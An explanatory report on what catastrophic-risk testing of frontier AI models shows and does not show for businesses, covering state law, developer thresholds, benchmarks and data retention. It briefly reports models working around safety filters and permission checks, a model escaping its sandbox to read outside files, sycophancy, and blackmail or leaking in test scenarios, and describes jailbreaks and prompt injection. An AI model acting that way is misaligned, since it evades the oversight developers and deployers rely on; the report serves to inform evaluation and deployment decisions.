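# Privacy, reliability and liability when businesses deploy AI models that have passed catastrophic-risk tests

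## What does catastrophic-risk testing examine, and what does a pass mean?

Catastrophic-risk testing checks whether an AI model could contribute to mass casualties or similarly extreme harm, and whether its safeguards prevent this. The companies that build the most capable models run most of these tests themselves, usually shortly before a release. Government institutes and private research groups also run some. Businesses that buy access to the same models for ordinary work have other questions: where their data will go, how often the model will be wrong, who pays for a mistake, and whether the model will still be on sale next month.

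Suppose a bank wants an assistant on its website to answer customers' questions, and buys access to a model instead of training its own. The *model* is the trained network that turns an input (a customer's question) into an output (a reply). The *provider* is the company that developed the model or supplies access to it. The bank is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the technology in its own work or offers it to its customers. The *AI system* is the model together with the instructions the bank has written, the account records the assistant can look up, the permissions that limit what it may do and the staff who check its work. If the bank also lets the assistant block a lost card, order a new one and correct the address on file, the system is an *agent*, because it takes actions through tools, often over many steps.

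When people say that a model has passed, they usually mean that its developer tested it for catastrophic risks and then decided to release it. There is usually no certificate. The decision rests on a choice of which harms to consider, a set of thresholds, the tests, the safeguards, and a judgement about whether these are good enough.

### Which harms count

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes its focus as "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". Four subjects recur in the company's assessments: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions, in the worst case beyond human control) and automated AI research. Automated research harms nobody directly, but the worry is that a model that does much of the work of improving AI could bring on dangerous abilities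 faster than anyone can test for them.

Two American states have defined catastrophic risk in law. California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, and Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) describes it as the first American statute on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's building, storage, use or release of a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or to more than $1 billion in property losses.

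Size is only half of the definition. The model must also do one of these things:

- give "expert-level assistance" with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evade the control of its developer or user.

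This definition would not cover an assistant that quoted the wrong mortgage rate to every customer of a bank, however large the losses, because an honest misquotation is none of the things it lists. As worded, it would also exclude a cyberattack that a human supervised throughout, although developers do test whether models help human hackers. The statute's list does not include automated AI research. The law also excludes information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form, and an analysis by the California State Assembly lists an exemption for losses in the value of shares.

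New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally used a different threshold. The original text, from the New York State Senate, defined "critical harm" as "the death or serious injury of one hundred or more people" or at least $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property. On 27 March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments that replace this definition, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeals the old article and adopts California's term "catastrophic risk" and its threshold of "more than fifty people or more than one billion dollars". The bill takes effect on 1 January 2027.

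Both statutes use "deploy" to mean that a developer makes a model available to others. When a bank builds an assistant on an Anthropic model, the statutes therefore treat Anthropic as the one deploying the model, whereas most businesses would say the bank is.

### Frameworks and thresholds

A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Developers began writing these voluntarily. California now requires one from every large frontier developer, and New York will too. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and has more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting its affiliates. The framework must explain how the company sets its thresholds, what protective measures it applies, how it reviews both before a release,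 and how it uses outside assessors. The two states' framework requirements are nearly identical, though New York requires the description to be "in detail". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls them identical.

Neither law sets the thresholds. The developer chooses and publishes them, and must then keep to them. In New York a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The state can therefore punish a company for breaking its own rule, but can do much less about a rule that was too lax. Developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a model, and may not make materially false statements about them.

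A *capability threshold* is the level of a dangerous ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 sets out two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. (A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model.) A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could really help a person with basic technical training who is trying to make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can substitute for rare expert talent, which Anthropic regards as the bottleneck in developing new weapons.

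The threshold for automated AI research concerns the pace of development. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the company's internal measures did not show a sustained doubling in the speed of development attributable to AI. Misalignment has no comparable threshold. Anthropic rates that risk in words, and in August 2026 it raised the rating from "very low" to "low" because its models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

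The criteria for passing change over time. *Section 2*, a summary of the tests on an earlier Claude model, notes that the third version of Anthropic's framework, adopted in February 2026, puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for AI research and novel weapons. A pass in January may therefore mean something different from a pass in October, even at the same company.

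### Tests, safeguards and the decision to release

Testers first have to choose which version of the model to examine. Anthropic sometimes uses a "helpful-only" version without safeguards to measure what the underlying network can do, since refusals can hide its abilities. It also tests the version with safeguards to learn how the model will behave when the public uses it.

Some tests are automated. For Mythos 5.1, the automated biology tests included designing RNA sequences and predicting how the shell of a virus used in gene therapy would package its contents, and the cyber tests included finding and exploiting software flaws. In other tests, people use the model to work on a hard scientific problem, and graders judge their results. Testing for misalignment requires different evidence, because what a model tends to do matters as much as what it can do. Anthropic ran an automated audit of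 Mythos 5.1's behaviour and monitored the model's use inside the company. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, Anthropic caught the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks. Anthropic attributed these cases to the model trying to finish the user's task and saw no sign of an independent goal.

If the tests reveal a dangerous ability, the developer adds safeguards and tests those too. The main safeguard in Anthropic's models is the classifier, a program that screens exchanges with the model and blocks certain subjects. Testers then look for jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request that get past the classifier. A developer can also restrict who may use the model. Anthropic combines the two approaches by releasing the same network under two names. Fable, which is on general sale, has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while Mythos has looser ones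 and is available only to vetted users.

The developer decides whether to release a model, and can do so even if some test results are unclear. One test of Mythos 5.1 measured how well a version without safeguards could run a simulated covert influence campaign. The score fell in the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive and released the model. It said the test had become so easy that it no longer separated strong models, and that the campaign's targets were simulated people.

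### Who does the testing

Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house. Outside evaluators contributed to its risk ratings and to the launch decision. They included METR, a research group that measures what AI models can do. California and New York both require large developers to report how far third parties were involved, so buyers can find this out.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the American government. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, dated 5 May 2026, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The other two developers with agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI, signed theirs in August 2024 and have since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements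 with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. By the May 2026 announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that remained unreleased. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

That count indicates only the level of activity, since the announcement does not list the models or the results. The announcement's stated subject is national security, including the state of international competition in AI. The scheme relies on agreements with the developers. NIST describes "driving voluntary product improvements" and does not mention any power to block a release. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law requiring developers to submit their models.

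Britain's counterpart, the AI Security Institute, also depends on developers for early access. In September 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the institute had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model for the first time. Two months later, the system card for the model's successor, Mythos 5.2, included a section on the institute's testing. Two consecutive versions of the same product therefore went on sale after testing by different sets of outsiders.

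### Three meanings of a pass

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are again one network with two sets of safeguards. Both passed in the loose sense, but "passed" can refer to at least three different findings about them, so a buyer who hears the word should ask which finding the speaker means.

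**The model lacks the dangerous ability.** Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 did not reach CB-2, which concerns novel biological and chemical weapons. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the evidence. Participants worked with the model for up to 16 hours on scenarios about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and rare-earth elements, presumably harmless stand-ins for weapons work. In the bacteriophage group, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have done the task in that time without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the rare-earth group. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for those made with Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing literature that was only superficially relevant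 and overrating the novelty of small variations.

So the model saved people a great deal of time but still fell short as a replacement for an expert. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees with the decision but complains that nobody has explained how high the number would have had to be to cross the threshold. The complaint is fair, because without a figure fixed in advance, outsiders can check the data but not the verdict. The poor judgement that helped keep Mythos 5.2 below the threshold would also be a fault for businesses paying to use the model.

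Anthropic also decided that the model had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but Mowshowitz disagrees on this point. Days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. If the threshold was still a sustained doubling, as in the Opus 5.5 card, the central estimate is just below it and the upper one is well above. METR's figure is therefore too close to the threshold to settle the matter, and a pass of this kind can depend on whose measurement the developer accepts.

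**The model has the ability, and the developer judges the safeguards adequate.** Here the pass depends on the safeguards. When Anthropic launched an earlier model, Fable 5, in June, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that without safeguards, people could misuse the model's abilities in areas such as cybersecurity to cause serious damage. Anthropic released it with filters that diverted some queries to an older model. By the same reasoning, Anthropic can offer Fable 5.2 to everyone because of its biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations that want Mythos 5.2 must apply. Such a pass holds only for the configuration that the developer tested and the users it had in mind, and a new jailbreak could invalidate it without any change in the model.

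**An outside tester found nothing that stopped the release.** METR and the AI Security Institute both examined Mythos 5.2, and the launch went ahead. A tester may still have found a problem that the developer decided to accept. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity, disclosed it and released the model. Objections can also come after launch. Gangwar (2026) notes in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that government directives had taken earlier Fable and Mythos models off the market, as happened to Fable 5 in June 2026.

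## Why does a pass leave fitness for business use undecided?

A bank can learn from a system card whether a model might help someone build a weapon, but much less about whether to let the model answer its customers. Catastrophic-risk testing and the bank's decision differ in the kind of harm considered, what is tested, how severe a failure must be to count, how often failures matter, and who bears the loss.

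### Five mismatches

Testers check whether a model could help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and whether people could lose control of it. A bank worries about an assistant that misquotes an overdraft fee, shows one customer another's balance or goes offline on payday. A test of virology knowledge cannot reveal any of these faults. The concerns overlap a little, since both testers and banks worry about an agent that ignores its permissions, but the tests don't cover most of what the bank worries about.

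Testers examine a model, sometimes in a version that lacks safeguards and that customers can't buy. A bank uses that model as part of a larger system, and many of the system's errors will come from the other parts, such as an out-of-date fee table, a badly worded instruction or a permission that allows too much. Two banks could therefore buy the same model and have very different error rates.

Anthropic's low rating for Mythos 5.1's sandbox escape is reasonable on a scale that runs up to mass casualties, but an incident that rates low on that scale can still be serious for a business. For example, if a bank's agent read files it had no permission to open, the bank might have to tell its regulator and its customers.

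A tester looking for a dangerous ability wants to know the best a model can do, while the bank wants to know how often it goes wrong. One workable weapon design in a hundred attempts would be alarming, because a determined user can try a hundred times. But a model that does a job brilliantly one time in ten is no use at a help desk, and a model that could never help a terrorist may still give one customer in fifty a wrong answer.

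The victims of an engineered pandemic would mostly be people who had never chosen to use AI, which gives governments good reason to take an interest. An ordinary error by the assistant costs the bank or its customer money. Law and contracts determine how the parties divide the loss, and the developer that decided to release the model may bear none of it. The bank's insurance may not cover the loss either. Gartner (2026), a research firm that advises companies on technology, warned corporate lawyers in April that insurers were increasingly adding AI exclusions to traditional policies.

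A made-up example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose the assistant handles 100,000 conversations a month, makes a costly error in 0.5% of them, and each error loses $200. Then

expected monthly loss = 100,000 × 0.005 × $200 = $100,000.

At 500 a month, these small errors cost $1.2 million a year. Reaching California's $1 billion threshold would take five million of them, or more than 800 years at this rate, and the law would not add them together anyway. So a test for catastrophes could work perfectly and detect none of them. A tester who read 100 of the conversations would probably not see any costly errors.

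The bank can't decide whether to use the assistant just from the $100,000 cost of errors. If its human staff made the same kind of error in 0.8% of conversations (another invented figure), the assistant would save $60,000 a month in errors alone. Errors can also cluster in ways the average doesn't show. Because every customer talks to the same system, one wrong line in the fee table could cause all 500 errors in an afternoon, whereas employees are less likely to all make the same mistake at the same time. A bank can weigh these savings and risks against each other, but catastrophic-risk testing involves no such trade-off, since nobody would accept a small chance of a pandemic in return for faster customer service.

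### What companies say holds them back

Much of the survey evidence comes from Gartner, which sells advice to the executives it surveys, so it benefits when they worry. In May and June 2025, it surveyed 360 IT leaders who were rolling out generative AI tools (Gartner, 2025). More than 70% put regulatory compliance among their top three challenges in deploying AI productivity assistants widely. Only 23% were very confident that their organisation could manage security and governance when introducing such tools.

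Gartner (2026) ranked information integrity as the top emerging risk of early 2026 in a quarterly report that draws on risk managers, auditors and senior executives. It attributed this to the spread of AI-enabled decisions and to uncertainty about what companies must disclose about their AI. This risk is close to the bank's fear of wrong answers, although "information integrity" could also cover several other fears.

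In November and December 2025, Gartner (2026) surveyed 782 leaders of infrastructure and operations, the people who keep a company's computers running. In their area, 28% of AI uses fully succeeded and met expectations for returns, 20% failed outright, and about half fell in between. Leaders with at least one success mainly credited building AI into existing workflows and having the full support of business executives. Neither is a property of the model, so the developer could not have tested for them.

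The largest sample is a Gartner survey of 2,002 chief information officers (CIOs) and technology executives, conducted from May to July 2026. Gibson (2026), in *‘Volume is not value’ when it comes to AI*, reports that only 13% of CIOs said their enterprise had realised significant or transformational value from AI. About half (51%) expected AI to raise the total cost of owning technology, even though 58% were under more pressure to use it to cut costs. Results were more positive in a separate Gartner survey of more than 1,000 leaders of business functions, where 58% saw some positive value. This is compatible with the first survey because "some" value is a much lower bar than "significant" value.

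Gartner also says that CIOs and IT leaders see AI risk growing faster than AI value in their organisations. *AI risk is rising faster than AI value* (Gibson, 2026) reports this without a percentage, sample or question wording, and "risk" could mean anything from a data leak to an overspent budget. The article reports more specifically that 71% of organisations expected to deploy agents within 12 months but only 21% had the means to govern them. *Gartner says CIOs must apply the brakes on AI* (Martins, 2026) covers a November keynote in which the Gartner analyst Daryl Plummer described "AI inflation during a trust recession". He said that one AI project in five succeeds, the same as a year earlier, and that companies were spending 18 times more for each success than two years before.

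Executives in these surveys name compliance, security, governance and cost as the obstacles, and a company would still face all of them after its provider's model had passed every catastrophic-risk test. The surveys do not show how many projects failed because a model was unreliable, since a project can also fail through poor planning or lack of demand.

### Business-relevant results in release documents

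Developers' release documents already cover more than catastrophic risks. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports on prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that a system will read, such as an email or a web page. Mythos 5 achieved the best result to date on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. On safety tests of coding and computer use, it scored between two earlier Anthropic models. Both results matter to a bank whose assistant reads customers' emails.

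Anthropic's card for Sonnet 5, also from June, reports marked improvement since Sonnet 4.6 on hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It also reports that Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests in Anthropic's coding tool much more reliably, but refused more legitimate ones too.

The more recent September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers cyber abilities as well as the biology, misalignment and influence tests already described. Anthropic reports that the pair has the strongest overall cyber abilities of any model it has released, and that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of the card's cyber tests. A security firm might buy the model for this ability. The bank can infer that the model is good with code, which is some help, but not that it will read a fee table correctly.

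A card cannot contain several facts that the bank needs, because they depend on the bank:

- how often its own assistant gives wrong answers about its own products;
- what a typical error costs, and how many its staff would catch;
- whether an injected instruction could reach a tool that moves money or changes an address;
- what the contract provides on data, compensation and the withdrawal of a model.

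"Markedly improved" also compares a model with its predecessor, but the bank needs to know the model's actual error rate. If a model's false statements fell from 4% to 2% (invented figures again), that would be a marked improvement, but the new rate would still be four times the one in the example above.

The June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 illustrates the difference between a model and a system. Anthropic had found problems in some areas of child safety and addressed most of them by changing the system prompt, or standing instructions, of claude.ai, its chat service. It was still working on a fix in the training of future models. A business that uses the model through its own software writes its own system prompt, so it should not assume that the model comes with the claude.ai changes.

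### Whether safety scores measure anything besides ability

A buyer who does find a relevant score in a release document has another problem, which is that the score may mostly reflect how capable the model is in general. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined this for benchmarks that researchers had labelled as safety tests. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, covering subjects such as general knowledge, mathematics and medicine. They put the scores on a common scale in a table *B*, with a row for each model, and computed the first principal component, *PC*<sub>1</sub>, which is the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. It accounted for about 71% of the variation. The capability score of model *i* is then

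capability score<sub>*i*</sub> = (*B* · *PC*<sub>1</sub>)<sub>*i*</sub>.

Finally, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the same order, zero means no relation, and a negative value means that more capable models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark. They treated anything under 40% as low. For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

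Several "safety" benchmarks largely measure general ability. TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, had a correlation of 81.2% with general ability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, which measures how well a model's answers match human preferences in conversation. Ren and colleagues called the danger "safetywashing", because a company can train a bigger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety.

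A bank has less reason to object to this than a safety researcher does. If a more capable model repeats fewer falsehoods, the bank benefits whatever the benchmark is called. But the score adds little to what the bank already knew from the ability tests, and it will not identify a model that is unusually truthful for its ability.

Some other qualities that matter to businesses did not closely track ability. Resistance to sycophancy had a correlation of −66.8% with ability, so the more capable models were more inclined to agree with the user. For calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, the result depended on the measure. Root-mean-square calibration error, which compares confidence with accuracy directly, had a correlation of only 20.1% with accuracy. The Brier score had a correlation of 95.5%, because it also improves when a model is right more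 often. Two perfectly calibrated models can therefore get different Brier scores, where lower is better. On two-option questions, a model that is 70% confident and right 70% of the time scores 0.21, while one that is 95% confident and right 95% of the time scores about 0.05.

The models in that study are now old, and the correlations may have changed. For example, Sonnet 5 is less sycophantic than its predecessor, so sycophancy need not grow with each new model. Ren and colleagues also point out that a low correlation does not prove that a benchmark is good. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found significant shortcomings. It recommends, among other things, better probabilistic measures and a clearer account of what a benchmark cannot measure.

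*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) brought the question closer to business use by examining whether a developer could rely on a single safety score when choosing a model for an agent. Three benchmarks ranked the same 18 models in different orders. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best score on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. But it resisted only 32% of the planted instructions in InjecAgent, a prompt-injection test, and when it judged records of other agents' behaviour, it recognised only 4% of the harmless ones as harmless. Its good AgentHarm score may partly reflect incompetence, since a weak agent fails at harmful tasks as well as useful ones.

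A program can beat some models on one of the headline scores without reading the records. R-Judge, the benchmark built on those records, uses the *F*<sub>1</sub> score, which combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with how often it is right when it calls a record unsafe. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 2π/(1 + π). In R-Judge π is 0.527, so the program scores 0.690, higher than five of the 21 real models.

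Wang and colleagues also compared the safety scores with success on 40 retail customer-service tasks, which are similar to the work the bank wants done. Models with more general knowledge tended to succeed more often (a correlation of +0.60 across 20 models). After adjusting for knowledge, the researchers detected no further link between any of the three safety scores and success. This is weak evidence that no link exists, because a panel this small could reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.62 or more. An earlier trade-off between two benchmarks had looked strong with seven models but disappeared with 18. The more knowledgeable models also tended to do worse in fictional scenarios that tested whether they would blackmail someone or leak information.

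### A pass as evidence of a careful developer

A pass may matter more as evidence about the company than about the model. A developer that pays for months of testing, invites outsiders in and publishes embarrassing incidents is probably careful in other ways too, so a buyer with no other information could sensibly prefer it to one that publishes nothing.

A pass does not help a buyer much in choosing between the leading developers, because every model they sell has passed in the loose sense that its developer decided to release it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses public evidence to score ten models on a common scale. Their capability scores are close, between 0.86 and 0.92, but their scores for resistance to repeated attacks range from 0.15 to 0.52. The comparison is rough, since the ten models were hand-picked and 13 of the 70 underlying values are estimates. If the pattern is right, a buyer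 would learn more from the individual results in a release document than from knowing that the model was released. How a developer reports bad results is also probably better evidence of care than the pass itself.

### The case for narrow tests

Catastrophic-risk testers need not also check whether a bank's model gets overdraft fees right. Few people can judge whether a model would help to make a nerve agent, and some of their work needs classified settings. The bank knows its products, its customers and the cost of its errors better than any outsider does. It also has a reason to test because it stands to lose money, whereas the potential victims of a pandemic can't protect themselves by negotiating a contract or returning a product. A combined verdict could be worse than two separate ones if good customer service made up for weak safeguards against weapons.

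The division of labour works only if buyers do their part. Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 people at organisations with at least 250 employees and found that those that regularly audited and assessed their AI systems were more than three times as likely to report high value from generative AI. (The dates and sample size match those of the compliance survey, so the respondents may be the same.) This is a correlation, and well-run companies may be better at both auditing and making money. Many companies lack basic guidelines. Gibson reports that in the 2026 survey of 2,002 executives, only 31% of CIOs had guidelines for deciding when a pilot should not go into production, and only 17% had guidelines for abandoning low-value AI already in use.

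In TechTarget's *The AI safety crunch and how enterprises should deal with it* (2026), Lauren Kornutick, another Gartner analyst, suggests that companies match their controls to the risk of each use, ask whether they need frontier models for everything, and add an independent assessment to their purchasing process, as some states are beginning to require of developers. An assessment copied from a law on catastrophic risk will have the same narrow scope as the law, so the buyer should add questions about the task at hand.

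A company's own trial can also mislead it. In Gartner's *Scaling AI Means Closing the Risk Gap* (2026), the analyst Rita Sallam warns that testing AI in limited, controlled scenarios creates a "dangerous illusion of safety". She was talking about companies' pilot projects, in which a small group of users tries a system under supervision. The bank in the example could run a pilot of 200 conversations, see one costly error or none, and then open the assistant to everyone.

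## Where does a company's data go when it is sent to a model?

Even a pilot of 200 conversations sends real customers' details outside the bank. Suppose a customer writes that she has missed two loan payments because she is being treated for cancer, and an employee asks the bank's AI assistant to draft a reply. The prompt contains her name, her balance and her diagnosis. Several companies may keep copies of the prompt, for anywhere from a few minutes to a few years.

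### From the employee's screen to deletion

When the employee types a sentence, the bank's application may add its standing instructions, the customer's account record and the customer's earlier emails before sending it all to the model. If the application keeps a log, bank staff with access can read the exchange for as long as the bank stores it, whatever the provider has promised. Records may last longer than a company expects if it gives staff a provider's own app. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, transcripts of sessions on employees' machines, in apps such as Claude Code, are available through a compliance tool for six years unless the company sets its own period or has a zero-retention arrangement.

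The bank may buy the model from a cloud company instead of its developer, which can change who handles the data. Amazon's cloud, for example, offers Claude through Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic processes the data, and through Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon does. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models. In *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, Singh (2025), a Microsoft employee, explained that Microsoft kept prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, in an environment that OpenAI could not access. That answer dates from February 2025, so a buyer should check the current terms.

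The prompt is encrypted as it travels, but the provider's computers normally have to decrypt it before the model can process it. Answering the prompt does not change the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). The prompt's contents could enter the weights only if someone later trained the model on the conversation.

As the model reads text, it computes intermediate results called keys and values. Providers often cache these so the model doesn't have to recompute them when the next request begins with the same text. OpenAI may store them in encrypted form for up to 24 hours on the machine that computed them. Anthropic keeps them in memory until the cache expires, then promptly deletes them. The cache contains information derived from the customer's letter, but not as a readable transcript.

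Some features keep data for much longer because they need it to work. OpenAI's Responses API, which a customer's software uses to send requests, stores responses for at least 30 days by default. A separate feature for continuing conversations stores them until the customer deletes them. Anthropic keeps batch jobs for 29 days, and uploaded files until the customer deletes them or they expire. If two programmers at the bank send the same letter to the same model through different features, the provider may therefore keep it for very different lengths of time.

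Providers also keep logs to detect misuse. By default, OpenAI keeps these logs, which can include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people. Anthropic's default is less clear. According to its documentation, it does not retain conversation content by default, but the same documentation lists a setting called "Standard data retention (30-day retention)". A bank with no special arrangement should plan for 30 days of retention and confirm the period with its provider.

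Software does most of the checking, but people sometimes read the logs too. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years, and approved reviewers can read it, with their access recorded. Customers can't easily judge the chance of a false alarm, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had disclosed its specific criteria for flagging content by August 2026, though a letter about cancer and loan payments should not look like a cyberattack.

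The assistant may also pass part of the letter to a connected service, such as a search engine or an outside database. The operator of that service can read what it receives and keep it under its own policy, and OpenAI warns customers of this. (An assistant can also disclose data through its answers and actions, which is a different problem from storage.)

The provider deletes its copy at the end of the period. Anthropic does this automatically after 30 days for the models that require retention, except for flagged content and data the law requires it to keep. A record deleted from a live database survives in a backup until someone overwrites or deletes the backup too. The bank should ask its own IT department and each company that the data passes through whether the stated period includes backups.

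### Not training, not keeping and not reading

Providers make three promises that buyers often confuse. One is not to train on customers' data. This limits how the provider uses the data, but a provider could still store every prompt for years. OpenAI has made this promise to API customers since March 2023, and Anthropic makes it for the data it retains. Both let customers opt in to training.

A provider's promise not to keep a company's data limits how long the provider has it. The provider's systems still read the data while processing it, and automated filters may check it for misuse.

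A promise that the provider cannot read the data is the hardest to keep, and the wording matters. "Our employees can't see it" is a weaker promise than "our systems can't see it", as *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out. Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI announced in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), makes the weaker promise. It works like this:

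1. The customer's prompts and responses stay in storage that the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage under encryption keys that the customer controls.
2. OpenAI's software examines related requests together, because some misuse is visible only across many of them.
3. If it finds a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the activity, but not the text.
4. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share the content, for example to appeal.

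So a program still processes the information about the customer's cancer, even if no OpenAI employee reads it. Anthropic is taking a similar approach with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which stores data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls, according to *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. As of August 2026, neither company had published an independent audit of its design. OpenAI's documentation now cites a technical white paper, which helps, but the paper is the company's own description of its system.

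Some business customers can also hold their own encryption keys, an option listed in OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*. This protects stored copies from a thief who does not have the keys. The model still receives readable text, because it must process that text to answer.

### Zero data retention and its exceptions

*Zero data retention* is a provider's promise not to store a customer's prompts and outputs after processing a request, with stated exceptions. Customers have to apply for it. The table compares an ordinary OpenAI API account with one that has zero retention, based on OpenAI's current documentation.

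| Copy of the data | Ordinary account | Zero data retention |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and responses in misuse logs | Up to 30 days | Not kept |
| Output stored by the Responses API | At least 30 days by default | Not kept |
| Cached keys and values | Up to 24 hours | Up to 24 hours |
| Uploaded files and saved conversations | Until deleted | May still be kept until deleted |
| Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse | Kept for manual review | Kept for manual review |
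| Data sent to a connected service | That service's policy | That service's policy |

The bank's programmers can therefore undo much of the protection by choosing a feature that needs storage. OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention for particular customers and models after giving written notice. Under one such arrangement, called Safety Retention, OpenAI can keep content that its classifiers flag, and its staff can read it. OpenAI limits this to cases where it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

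Anthropic's exceptions are broader in some respects. It may store inputs and outputs when needed to comply with the law or combat misuse or harm, and it keeps the results of its safety classifiers regardless. Its older form of zero retention does not cover the ordinary chat interfaces of its Team and Enterprise plans, or its spreadsheet add-in. It also does not normally cover the most capable models, because Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a default minimum retention period of 30 days for Fable 5 and its successors.

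Anthropic also enables zero retention separately for each organisation on an account. If the bank's mortgage subsidiary opens its own organisation, the new organisation does not inherit the arrangement. Even with zero retention, OpenAI keeps audit logs of administrative events, such as a change to a user or an access key, but these logs do not contain prompts.

### The bank's duties under European law

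If the customer lives in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) normally applies. The bank is the *controller*, because it decides why and how to use her data. The provider is normally a *processor*, which handles the data on the bank's behalf. Article 28 requires a contract that binds the processor to the controller's instructions and makes it delete or return the data when the service ends. OpenAI offers business customers a data processing addendum for this purpose.

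A processor that decides for itself why and how to use the data becomes a controller for that use. A provider that keeps flagged prompts for two years to protect its own service is arguably a controller for that use, though its contract may describe its role differently.

The bank also needs a lawful basis for using the data. Servicing the loan contract would probably cover the customer's name and balance. Her diagnosis is health data, which Article 9 forbids organisations to use unless a further condition applies, such as her explicit consent. The bank may be able to avoid the problem by removing the diagnosis from the prompt, since a model can draft a letter about missed payments without being given the reason for them.

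Sending her data outside the European Economic Area also requires a legal mechanism. This can be a European Commission decision that the destination protects data adequately, or the Commission's standard contractual clauses, signed by the parties. Choosing where data is stored does not always determine where it is processed. OpenAI, for example, offers both storage and processing in Europe, but only storage in Britain and Japan. Account details, billing data and usage statistics may leave the chosen region regardless.

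The customer can ask the bank to erase her data, and the bank normally has a month to respond. It can refuse to erase records that it must keep by law or needs for a legal claim. Logs kept for 30 days will often have been deleted by the time the bank replies, but saved conversations and uploaded files will not, so the bank needs to know which features its programmers used.

Erasure is much harder if personal data has entered the model itself. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, concluded in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract the personal data used in training, or obtain it through queries, by any means reasonably likely to be used. Regulators have to judge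 this case by case.

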